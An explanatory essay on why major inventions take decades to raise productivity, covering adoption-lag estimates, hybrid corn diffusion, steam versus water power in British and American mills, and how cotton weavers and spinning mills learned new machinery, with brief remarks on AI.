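# Why major inventions take decades to change the economy, and whether AI could shorten the wait

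## What the lag between invention and impact is and how it is measured

Major inventions usually work for years or decades before they change an economy. In 1954, engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made a silicon cell that turned sunlight into electricity. Solar power took more than half a century after that to gain a material share of its market, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. Economists and historians have studied similar waits in steam power, electricity, medicine, shipping and computing, and they disagree about the causes. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems produce inventions of their own, because more knowledge shortens a wait only if a lack of knowledge caused it.

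An *invention* is the first demonstration that a device or process works. First commercial use follows when someone sells it or what it makes. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology among those who could use it, may continue for decades after that. Measurable impact comes when enough people use the technology well enough to change the statistics for output, trade or living standards.

Hybrid corn, maize grown from the seed of deliberately crossed lines, shows how far apart these dates can be. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), the economist Zvi Griliches traced the modern breeding method to a "double cross" by D. F. Jones in 1918. Commercial use on a substantial scale began in the early 1930s. Farmers in parts of Iowa had hybrids on a tenth of their corn land in 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama reached that share only after 1948. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly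 all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, the Midwest's main corn-growing region. Counting from 1918, the lag could be about 12, 18, 30 or 40 years, depending on which of these later dates one uses. The impact has no single date either, because American corn yields, according to the economic historian Paul Rhode, rose rapidly over the rest of the century.

The starting date is just as open to choice. Michael Faraday generated an electric current with a moving magnet in 1831, New York's first commercial power station opened in 1882, and the surge in American factory productivity that historians usually credit to electric motors came in the 1920s. The lag is about 90 years if measured from Faraday's experiment and about 40 if measured from the power station's opening.

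### What counts as impact

Much of the debate about delay concerns *general-purpose technologies*. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term in a 1995 article. They applied it to technologies that are used in many industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in those industries. The steam engine and the electric motor are standard examples.

A major invention rarely pays off alone. The car needed roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as car factories, according to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of WIPO's 2026 report. *Complementary investment* means the buildings, skills, procedures and further inventions that a technology needs before it pays off. Existing equipment adds to the delay. Money already spent on an old machine is a *sunk cost* if the owner can't recover it by selling the machine, so the owner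 compares only the old machine's running cost with the full cost of a new one. An established firm may therefore sensibly keep equipment that a newcomer would never buy. Economists call this *lock-in*, and other switching costs, such as retraining, can also cause it.

To detect an impact, economists mostly look at productivity. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked or per worker. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, capital being the machines, buildings and other equipment. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 chairs a week. The owner buys machines that enlarge the factory's capital by 20%, and the same workers now make 1,100 chairs. Labour productivity has gone from 10 chairs per worker to 11, a rise of 10%. Part of that gain comes simply from having more machinery. A common formula for separating the two is

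Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A is TFP. The exponent 0.3 is roughly capital's share of income in the United States. With 20% more capital and the same labour, output should rise by 5.6%, since 1.2^0.3 is 1.056. It rose by 10%, so TFP rose by about 4% (1.10 divided by 1.056).

Now suppose the workers need a year to learn to use the machines, and output stays at 1,000 in the meantime. Labour productivity does not change, and TFP falls by about 5%, even though the machines work and the purchase was sound. A useful invention can therefore lower measured TFP while its users are still paying for it and learning to use it.

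### The S-shaped curve

Hybrid corn also gave economists their standard picture of diffusion. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn land under hybrid seed, state by state and district by district, and fitted a logistic curve to each:

P(t) = C / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share of land planted with hybrids in year t, C is the ceiling the share approaches, b is the slope, which sets how fast hybrids spread, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The share reaches half its ceiling in year t = −a/b. Growth is fastest at that midpoint and slow at the start and near the ceiling, which gives the curve its S shape. The share takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling when the slope is 1, and eight years when it is 0.5.

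Griliches could then look for the causes of each number separately. Starting dates differed because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality, and seed companies went first to places with a dense market and to places where strains from neighbouring areas would grow. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so Southern farmers cannot fairly be called slow for not planting them in 1936. The slopes depended largely on profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels per acre on good land, and farmers there switched faster. Profit also explained much of the variation in ceilings. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic, hybrids' share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

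An S-curve that fits the data well does not show why people waited to adopt a technology. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo review several rival explanations of the S shape in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, the 2026 working paper behind WIPO's estimates. In "epidemic" models, people adopt after learning from earlier users, so a shortage of information slows diffusion. In "rank" models, firms differ in size, skills and other respects, and those with the most to gain adopt first, even if everyone knows about the technology. Both kinds of model can produce an S-curve, so showing that a lack of information caused a delay requires other evidence.

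The logistic's second weakness is that it assumes a fixed ceiling. That suits a count of adopters but not *intensity of use*, which is how much they use the technology and for many technologies matters more. Almost no Iowa farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land at first, and most started with a small fraction, so the share of farmers who had adopted hybrids ran well ahead of the share of land planted with them. Similarly, a house with one light bulb and a house with electric heating both count as adopters of electricity. The share of houses with a connection cannot pass 100%, but consumption per house can keep rising for generations as incomes grow and appliances get cheaper. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that diffusion did not follow a logistic path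 when they measured intensity.

### Estimates across countries

An *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or industry. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

They did not look up the arrival dates. They inferred them from later use, by a method that Comin and Hobijn (2008) set out in full in an earlier version of the article. The raw material is a measure such as tonnage of steamships or kilowatt-hours generated. Their model treats a technology as a stream of improving versions. Just after arrival each new version is a large addition to a small stock, so use grows quickly; later additions count for less, and growth settles down. In simplified form:

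log of use = constant + effects of income + steady trend + c × ln(t − T)

T is the year of arrival, and only the last term depends on it. That term grows by about c/(t − T) a year, which is 0.2c five years after arrival and 0.02c after fifty. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another at the same date, the first country must have started more recently. The constant accounts for differences in the level of use, which separates intensity from timing. Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and c from American data, which they judged the most reliable, and used both for every other country.

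The procedure dates the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags range from 25 to 171 years, counted from the first American patent for a steamboat design in 1788. These dates are the ones that best fit a bend in a curve, and they can differ from the historical record. Japan's government, for example, owned steamships in the 1850s, though the model fits the Japanese data badly because the Second World War destroyed most of the merchant fleet.

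Fink and colleagues applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their averages and the event from which each lag is measured.

| Technology | Clock starts at | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First US steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 |
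| Passenger railways | First regular service, 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | Bell's invention, 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | First commercial power station, 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | Daimler's first motor vehicle, 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | The Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | Bell Labs cell, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | First microprocessor-based computer, 1973 | 14 |
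| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

In their abstract, Fink and colleagues say the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their results, since the only two technologies from after 2000 have average lags of 7 and 2 years. Weighting each technology by its number of countries gives an average lag of about 55 years for those from before 1950 and about 17 years for those from 1950 onwards, so the 15 looks more like a figure for the whole period since 1950.

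Some of the contrast between old and new technologies also comes from when the measurement starts. Solar power's lag is measured from its start in a laboratory, while 4G's is measured from its commercial launch, after years of development. 4G was also a new version of a service that telephone companies were already running. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average from discovery to regulatory approval, and measuring from the first sale would leave out all of that time. The electric car's lag of 37 years would be far more than a century if it were measured from the electric cars of the 1890s.

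Lags began shrinking long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn found that when one technology was invented ten years later than another, its lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, and that this rate was nearly the same before and after 1950. They also found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained 18%, which is a good reason to study what each technology needed.

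These averages measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it takes to raise productivity, and a technology can arrive without being used much. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separate arrival from intensity of use for 25 technologies. Over two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival times, but the gap in intensity of use widened, which Comin and Mestieri think explains the growing income gap of the twentieth century. In the data of Fink and colleagues, developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, though for 4G they are ahead, at 135%. A *follower country*, one that adopts a technology after others have worked out how to use it, can therefore get the technology early but still wait a long time to benefit from it.

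### What the averages leave out

Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, included only major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely. Their average leaves out inventions that failed or have yet to find a market. The typical wait among all inventions that worked in a first demonstration is therefore longer than 41 years, and the typical invention may never be widely adopted.

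The estimation discards further cases because their results are imprecise or implausible, such as arrival more than ten years before the invention. Fink and colleagues could use 57% of their country-technology pairs, and Comin and Hobijn 65%. For fertiliser, only 20 of 117 countries had usable estimates. Comin and Hobijn blame noisy data, wars and decolonisation, and records that begin long after the technology arrived. They add that poor countries often lack data on the older, slower technologies, which makes those countries' lags look shorter than they were.

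Recent technologies have also had less time to show long lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch in Norway, so a country that adopts it in 2040 cannot raise the average lag. The telegraph dates from 1835, so the data can include the slowest countries' lags of around a century. This difference must explain part of the measured decline, but it cannot explain all of it, because ships, telephones, cars and aircraft have each had more than a century to spread, and their average lags still fall from 119 years to 28. Tractors, which date from 1892, are an exception, with an average lag of 65 years. The evidence is weakest for the period after 1990, when the fall is steepest. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags in this period shrink by 5.7% with each later year of invention, but every technology in that group is a mobile network.

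A lag can have one or more of three kinds of cause. An *informational cause* is ignorance of a fact, design or method that would have shortened the delay. A *physical cause* is the time needed to build, replace, grow or test things in the world. An *institutional cause* lies in agreements, laws, organisations or opposition.

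## Steam engines and water wheels, 1770s to 1900

Steam engines ran in Britain for more than a century before they did much to raise productivity. Thomas Newcomen's first engine began pumping water from a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a far more fuel-efficient design in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates how much steam added to the growth of British labour productivity up to 1910. Steam added almost nothing before 1830, and its largest contribution came between 1850 and 1870, about a hundred years after Watt's patent.

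### Coal and cost

A Newcomen engine condensed steam inside its working cylinder, which cooled the cylinder on every stroke, so it had to be reheated for the next one. Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate chamber. This cut coal use from about 30 pounds to 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour (one horsepower supplied for one hour). Watt's engines still ran on low-pressure steam. Higher pressure gets more work out of the same coal, but it needs much better boilers, which took decades to develop.

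Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure steam engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century. Coal was very expensive there, so the tin mines had good reason to save fuel. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the Cornish design's extra fixed costs outweighed the fuel savings. High pressure became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Coal use then fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

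The table gives Crafts's figures for Britain. The annual cost covers coal, labour, depreciation and interest, in the money of the time.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 (Newcomen engine at a mine) |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 (Lancashire textile mill) |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
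| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

In 1830, steam power cost a Lancashire mill as much as it had in 1800, and water wheels still supplied as much of Britain's power as steam engines did. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms used hardly any.

The need for fuel delayed steamships even longer, because a ship has to carry its coal in space that could have held cargo. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, when marine engines burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. By 1870 they burned a quarter of that, and voyages of up to about 3,500 miles were profitable. By the 1890s ships needed so much less coal that the longer routes from Britain to the Far East and California were viable too.

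### What steam added to British growth

Crafts split steam's contribution into two parts. The first comes from more steam power per worker. It equals the engines' share of national income multiplied by the growth of horsepower per worker. For factory and mine engines in 1870–1910, that is 2.2% × 3.9%, or about 0.09% a year. The second comes from cheaper power. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.66 million horsepower was worth 1.84% of national output, or about 0.05% a year over the forty years. Together, the two parts come to 0.14% a year. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships.

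| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Crafts's accounts for the whole economy imply that labour productivity grew by about 0.4% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by a little over 1% a year from 1831 to 1873. Steam accounted for no more than about a twentieth of the growth in the first period, but roughly a quarter in the second.

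More than half of the 1850–70 peak in steam's contribution came from railways, which were a further invention and needed thousands of miles of track. Railways made their largest contribution 20 to 40 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. But stationary engines were also slow to have their full effect, and their contribution was still rising after 1870.

These estimates leave out benefits that spilled over to other industries, such as the gains from gathering factories in cities. Crafts thinks that including them would strengthen the case for a late peak, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. Another objection is that without steam, investors would have put their money elsewhere and earned a similar return. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued for counting only the saving from better technology. Counted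 that way, steam added about 0.2% a year in 1850–70 and less in every other period, so the timing hardly changes.

Crafts attributes the delay to the time needed to understand steam's potential when science was still primitive. The theory of heat did not explain why high pressure saved coal until around 1850. The Cornish engines complicate this account, because engineers had built them decades before anyone could explain them, and Lancashire's mill owners had sound financial reasons not to copy them. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that steam required a broad reorganisation of the economy, with workers moving into factories.

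### American mills

American flour and lumber mills were slow to adopt steam even though the switch required little reorganisation. A steam engine turned the same millstones and saws as a water wheel. By the 1850s steam was the cheaper source of power for manufacturers in most American locations, yet more than half of these mills still ran on water in 1880.

For *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) digitised the surviving manuscripts of the US Census of Manufactures for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. This gave them about 80,000 records, each describing one mill in one census year, from 1,199 "county-industries" (the flour mills or the lumber mills of a single county). They matched mills from one census to the next by business name, products and location to see which ones switched from water to steam.

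A simple comparison of steam mills with water mills would be misleading, because more ambitious or capable owners may have chosen steam. Hornbeck and colleagues used geography instead. The power available from a stretch of river is

horsepower = flow (cubic feet per second) × fall (feet) × 0.1134

A stream carrying 20 cubic feet of water per second down an 11-foot drop could supply about 25 horsepower, a common size for a mill, before losses in the wheel. Waterpower requires flow and fall in the same place, so two counties with equally large rivers and equally rugged land can have very different amounts of it. Hornbeck and colleagues compared counties with different amounts of waterpower, adjusting for total water flow, ruggedness, and access to markets and coal. They assume that milling would have developed the same way in these counties without the differences in waterpower.

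Counties with one standard deviation less waterpower, a typical difference between counties, had 65% fewer water-powered mills in 1850. Over the next decade, steam's share of mills rose by 6.8 percentage points more in these counties than elsewhere, and the number of mills and their total revenue each grew by about a fifth more. New mills drove this growth. Across the whole sample, 29% of the mills that opened in the 1850s used steam by 1860, compared with 8% of surviving water mills that had switched. By 1880 the figures were about 47% and 12%.

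The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. In local histories, Hornbeck and colleagues found that many switches to steam coincided with a change of owner, often from father to son. If a mill changed its name and its power source together, the matching could have counted it as one closure and one new steam mill.

They built a model in which mills open, grow, close and choose a power source, and fitted it to these patterns. They estimated that switching from water to steam cost about two months' revenue, about 90% of which was sunk investment in dams, ponds and wheels. The 90% figure depends partly on the assumption that owners could recover nothing from their waterworks, which is plausible for structures built into a particular site.

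### Recurring lock-in

Hornbeck and colleagues explain the continued use of water power in American mills by *recurring lock-in*, in which new firms choose the old technology and then become locked into it. A common explanation for slow adoption, that old firms keep their old equipment until they close, is incomplete here because the mills closed too quickly. Only 2% of the mills active in 1880 had existed in 1850, so almost every owner in 1880 had opened a mill when steam was available.

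A hypothetical flour mill opens in 1850 with sales of $2,500 a year, about the median. (The engine price and the extra earnings from steam are illustrative, and the other costs are the model's estimates.) A dam and wheel cost $433 to install, plus $269 a year in fixed running costs. An engine costs $600 and has fixed running costs of $757 a year, $488 more than water, because it needs an engineer and a constant fire however little the mill produces. Steam lowers the cost of producing each barrel of flour by about 9%. For a mill this small, that might add $230 a year to earnings, which is less than the extra $488 in fixed costs, so the owner sensibly chooses water even if he expects engines to get cheaper.

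By 1865 his sales have more than doubled and an engine costs $400. Steam would now add $540 a year to his earnings, about $50 more than its extra fixed costs. Someone building a new mill of this size would choose steam, which is now cheaper to install than a dam and wheel and more profitable to run. But the established owner already has a dam and cannot sell it. Switching would cost him $434, including $34 for alterations. At $50 a year he would need more than eight years to recover the money, and only about one mill in five survived from one census to the next, so he keeps the wheel. Factory owners with working steam engines later faced the same kind of choice over electric motors.

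Meanwhile another small mill has opened nearby. It also starts on water, because steam still does not pay for a mill its size. When the first mill closes a few years later, the second has grown, and its owner has the same reason not to switch. Some owners therefore remain locked in to water even as old firms close, because new firms keep starting small.

A fire could end the cycle by destroying the old investment. David and Andrew Luckenbach of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, had found their creek too weak to power their growing business. They installed steam engines in 1877, after their original mill burned down.

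### How much delay lock-in caused

In the model's simulations, steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 if switching costs nothing and in 1877 if switching is impossible. In the census data, steam's share was about 25% in 1860 and 32% in 1870, so it passed 30% in the late 1860s, a little over a decade later than in the simulation with free switching. *Gaining Steam* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024), a summary of an earlier draft, puts the delay from switching barriers at more than two decades, but that is the gap between the two hypothetical extremes. Even with free switching, the simulated mills take 24 years from 1830 to reach 30%, because engines were expensive at first. The high cost of early engines therefore explains more of the wait than switching barriers do.

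Ignorance of steam power seems to have done little to delay its adoption. Having more steam-powered neighbours did not lower the cost of adopting an engine, though one might expect it to if mill owners had lacked information. It did make steam slightly more productive, which Hornbeck and colleagues attribute to growing local skill in installing and running engines.

Each owner was making a reasonable choice for himself, so whether the slow transition was wasteful depends on that benefit to neighbours. In a simulation for 1850, buying up old waterworks at a cost of 1% of the industry's annual output brings a net gain of about 11% of annual output. If steam users do not help one another, the same purchase produces a net loss. Hornbeck and colleagues infer the size of this benefit from revenue growth that their model cannot otherwise explain in counties with little waterpower. If something else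 caused that growth, the case for speeding up adoption would be weaker.

Switching costs alone would not have slowed steam much. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two technologies with the same switching costs. Half of all firms would eventually use each one. One had high fixed costs and low costs per unit, like steam, and the other had the reverse. When the high-fixed-cost technology was new, it took 16 years to reach 47% of firms. The low-fixed-cost technology, when new, reached that share within a year. Small firms could afford it from the start, so they never bought the old equipment that would have locked them in, and its low price also drew more small firms into the industry. Hornbeck and colleagues suggest that cloud computing and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are technologies of this second kind, while heat pumps are more like steam.

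## How long cotton mill workers took to learn, 1780s to 1900

Unlike the switch from water to steam in flour mills, the move to cotton machinery changed the work itself, and workers took a long time to learn it. British engineers had solved the basic problems of the power loom by 1788, according to Invention & Technology, but weavers were still finding ways to get more out of it decades later. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) estimates that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much coarse cotton cloth per hour as a handloom weaver a century earlier. It attributes a third to a half of the technical progress behind that increase to what weavers learned on the job.

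### Tending a power loom

A loom raises some of the lengthwise threads (the warp), lowers the others, and shoots a shuttle through the gap. The shuttle carries the crosswise thread (the weft), which the loom then beats into place. Each pass of the shuttle is a *pick*. Power looms did automatically what handloom weavers did by hand, at about 130 picks a minute in the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, in the 1830s. The power loom weaver refilled shuttles, tied broken threads and dealt with whatever else stopped the loom. The table converts Bessen's estimates, some of them timed on working museum looms, to 130 picks a minute.

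| Problem on one loom | Running time between occurrences | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shuttle | 7 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Broken weft thread | 28 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Broken warp thread | 46 minutes | 1 minute |
| Shuttle jammed in the cloth | 96 hours | 50 minutes, with helpers |

These jobs are easy to describe, but it was hard to notice trouble early on one loom while working on another. Most early American looms kept running after the weft broke or ran out, and the weaver then had to back the loom up, possibly through hundreds of picks. Delay wasted time even when the loom didn't have to be backed up. A weaver who replaces an empty shuttle in 12 seconds loses less than 3% of the loom's time, but if she takes two minutes to get to it, she loses 23%.

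Bessen measures a weaver's skill by the share of time that a loom is running. A new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. At Lowell's Lawrence Company in 1835, a loom that never stopped would have made about 4.5 yards of cloth an hour. The average loom made 3.9, so it was running about 86% of the time.

Much of this skill was *tacit*, meaning that workers could learn it by practice but could not fully write it down. The right response depended on the yarn, the humidity and the quirks of the loom. Rick Randall, who runs old looms at a museum in Lowell, stopped one from throwing its shuttle by taping over rough surfaces one at a time until the fault went away. Such skill is partly knowledge, but a better manual could not have replaced the months of practice.

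### The third loom

The Lawrence Company's payroll records show each weaver's monthly output in one room of 144 looms from 1833 to 1855. New weavers improved quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer. Those tending three or four looms took longer to reach full speed than those tending two.

While training on two looms, a weaver made 2,783 fewer yards of cloth than an experienced weaver would have. On three looms, the shortfall was 10,502 yards. At the mill's normal hours, those losses equal about five weeks' full output from two looms and about three months' from three.

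Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, describes 1842 as a turning point because Lowell's mills gave each weaver three looms that year instead of two. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. The mills took about a year and a half to return to the old speed and roughly the old output per loom.

American mills had used power looms since the 1810s, and the cost of training helps to explain why they waited so long to give each weaver a third loom. Suppose a mill has three looms. If each weaver runs two, the mill needs one and a half weavers and loses 4,175 yards of cloth while they learn. If each weaver runs three, it needs one weaver and loses 10,502 yards. The mill therefore saves half a weaver's wages but loses an extra 6,327 yards. Suppose also that a weaver earns $150 a year and each yard earns the mill 3 cents after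 materials (both figures are illustrative). The extra training then costs $190 and saves $75 a year, so the weaver has to stay about two and a half years for the mill to recover the cost. If the mill earns only 2 cents a yard, the lost cloth is worth $127 and the weaver has to stay about 20 months.

By 1842 cloth prices had fallen relative to wages, and experienced weavers were staying longer. Bessen calculates that giving each weaver a third loom was profitable in 1842 but would not have been earlier. Mills then began to hire more local residents, including Irish immigrants who could not read. These local workers learned more slowly than literate women from New England farms but stayed longer.

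### Better looms, harder work or more skill

Between 1835 and 1855, hourly output per weaver in the Lawrence Company's weaving room grew by 2.9% a year, or about 80% in all. Output per loom barely changed, but the average number of looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4.

Better machinery accounts for little of the growth in weavers' output in this room. The company kept the same looms until 1867, and its records show only two relevant improvements, an automatic control for warp tension and a better machine for preparing cotton. Bessen compared weavers' output across the years, adjusting for their experience, and found that these changes added at most 7% over the two decades. The test could miss an invention that reduced only the work done while the loom was running, but a weaver with two looms spent about three minutes an hour on such work, so there was little to save.

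The number of looms per weaver rose by 86% over the period. Weavers' hourly pay rose by 9.6%, which could have led the mill to use more looms and fewer weavers without anyone learning anything new, but Bessen estimates that this would have raised looms per weaver by only about 1%.

Harder work is more difficult to rule out as an explanation for the extra output. The historians Caroline Ware and Hannah Josephson described the extra looms as exploitation. The mill paid weavers by the piece and first cut the rate in August 1842. Bessen argues that if weavers had produced more simply by working harder for more money, output should have peaked in June and July, before the cut. Instead, output per weaver showed no clear trend until it rose in early 1844. Payroll records do not measure effort, and Bessen accepts that weavers with three looms may well have worked harder. But output per loom fell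 at first, which suggests that extra effort was not enough until they had learned how to use it.

Learning also depended on management, because weavers could not learn to run three looms until an employer assigned them three. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's comparison of weavers in the early twentieth century, those in the United States and Britain tended far more looms than those in India, China or Japan, though the looms were much the same. Clark attributes the gap to harder work and rejects experience as the explanation. Bessen objects that years on the job are a poor measure of skill if an employer never assigns more looms. Effort, training and management would all affect the number of looms per weaver, so that number cannot settle the disagreement.

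Over the whole century, better machinery mattered much more than it did in that one room. In this table of Bessen's data, hourly output per weaver is the product of the two middle columns. The figures for 1810, and for looms per weaver in 1819, are estimates.

| Year and mill | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom per hour | Yards per weaver per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810, handloom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
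| 1819, Waltham | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 1835, Lawrence Company | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 1855, Lawrence Company | 3.4 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1879, six water-powered mills | 5.1 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 1879, five steam-powered mills | 6.0 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 1901, three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37 |

Bessen estimated how much each major invention raised a weaver's hourly output when mills first used it. Together, the inventions would have multiplied output by about 4.6, or 1.5% a year over a century. Actual growth was about 3.2% a year, so learning would account for roughly half. A more cautious method counts only the increase in looms per weaver between 1835 and 1879 as learning. By this method, learning contributed 1% a year, and inventions and other changes contributed 2.1%.

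This split is less certain than the result for Lowell, because the detailed payroll evidence ends in 1855. In the 1870s American mills began to use the weft fork widely. This device from the 1830s stops the loom when the weft breaks or runs out, which makes it easier to tend several looms at once, so some of the increase that Bessen counts as learning may have come from the device. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), still attributes much of the century's growth to better workers, who spent less time watching their looms.

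### Why skilled workers stayed scarce

Early Lowell mills had few experienced weavers to hire, so they trained young women, who often left soon afterward. In 1836, more than 90% of the women at one Lowell company came from homes over 20 miles away (Leunig 2003, *Piece rates and learning*). The women had to pay for board from their first week, when their cloth was worth very little. The mills therefore paid beginners by the day, bearing the cost of training, and required them to stay for a year.

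Bessen adds in *Learning by Doing* (2015) that early workers had trouble using their skills elsewhere, because machines and methods had not yet become standard. A worker gains little by accepting low pay during training if no other employer will value what she learns. Her employer loses what it spent on training her if she quits and goes home.

By the early twentieth century, mills could hire workers whom other mills had trained. Leunig studied ring spinners, who tended yarn-spinning machines, at the Lyman Mills in Holyoke, Massachusetts. The mills' payroll records for 1903 to 1912 show that hourly output rose by about a third over a worker's first two years. Complete beginners roughly doubled their output. To check whether average output rose because weak workers left, Leunig grouped the spinners by how long they stayed. Output rose within each group, and those who left early had started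 no worse than the rest. For five women who were almost certainly beginners, training cost an average of $120 in lost earnings, or 24 weeks of a trained spinner's pay. Bessen's figure for Lowell weavers in 1845 is $110 in dollars of the same value.

Lyman hired 134 spinners a year for every 100 jobs, compared with 22 at a British mill. Leunig estimates that cutting turnover to the British rate would have raised Lyman's output per worker by only 5%. Many of the new spinners seem to have already known the job, and they did not forget it during breaks. Leunig infers this earlier experience partly from older recruits' higher starting output, using census records for just 23 workers. Beginners ran fewer machines and earned piece rates, so they paid for their own training through lower wages. High turnover was probably a bigger obstacle in early Lowell, where few trained workers were available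 to replace those who left.

### Why weavers' pay rose slowly

Weavers at the Lawrence Company made about 80% more cloth per hour in 1855 than in 1835, for less than 10% more pay. For example, the company had cut the piece rate by 28% by early 1843, so once a weaver could make 50% more cloth with a third loom, she earned only 8% more than before.

In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, Bessen (2011) finds that automation made skill more valuable in the tasks that remained, and that weavers' wages eventually rose. Bessen argues that pay rises when other employers can use a worker's skills and compete for them, which takes time with a new technology.

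The power loom destroyed the value of a skill that British handloom weavers already had. Factory spinning had first made them prosperous by producing more yarn for them to weave, as Allen (2016) explains in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. Their average pay then fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine, and the Luddites broke machines during the same period. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) emphasise that the power-loom workers who replaced them were fewer and earned less. Low pay in the new factories could therefore reflect a surplus of workers with few other options, as well as skills that other employers did not yet value. Wage records alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

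### Learning to run a spinning mill

Mill owners also had to learn. Before the 1760s most spinners worked at home and made one thread at a time. British inventors then developed three machines that spun many threads at once. The real price of the finest yarn soon fell, from 1,091 pence a pound in 1785 to 76 in 1800. But almost all of these machines needed water or steam power, so spinning had to move into mills, and no one knew the best way to build or run one.

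Owners had to carry power to machines on several floors and keep cotton moving from one process to the next. Vibration could shake the walls apart, and gas lamps could set fire to cotton dust. Owners also had to work out how to pay workers. Piece rates had suited home spinners, but in a mill each person's output depended on the pace of the whole production line.

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) measures how much the need to reorganise production mattered, using government surveys of 340 French spinning mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840. It compares spinning with metalworking and papermaking, which adopted new technology in the same period but did not have to reorganise because they had used centralised plants for centuries.

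In 1806 a spinning mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker, by value, as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Output per worker nearly quadrupled at the 10th percentile and rose by about 40% at the 90th. Average output per worker rose to about 2.3 times its 1806 level. (Juhász and colleagues call this 82% growth, but their figure is a difference in natural logarithms.) In metalworking and papermaking, more and less productive plants both improved, so the gap did not narrow as it did in cotton spinning.

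Few weak spinning mills caught up; most closed, and better ones opened. Only 5% of the mills operating in 1806 survived to 1840, compared with 38% of metalworking plants between 1811 and 1840. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, even after adjusting for the type of machine. If mills had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older ones should have been more productive. Owners who built later could copy better designs, while earlier owners had already spent their money on a building.

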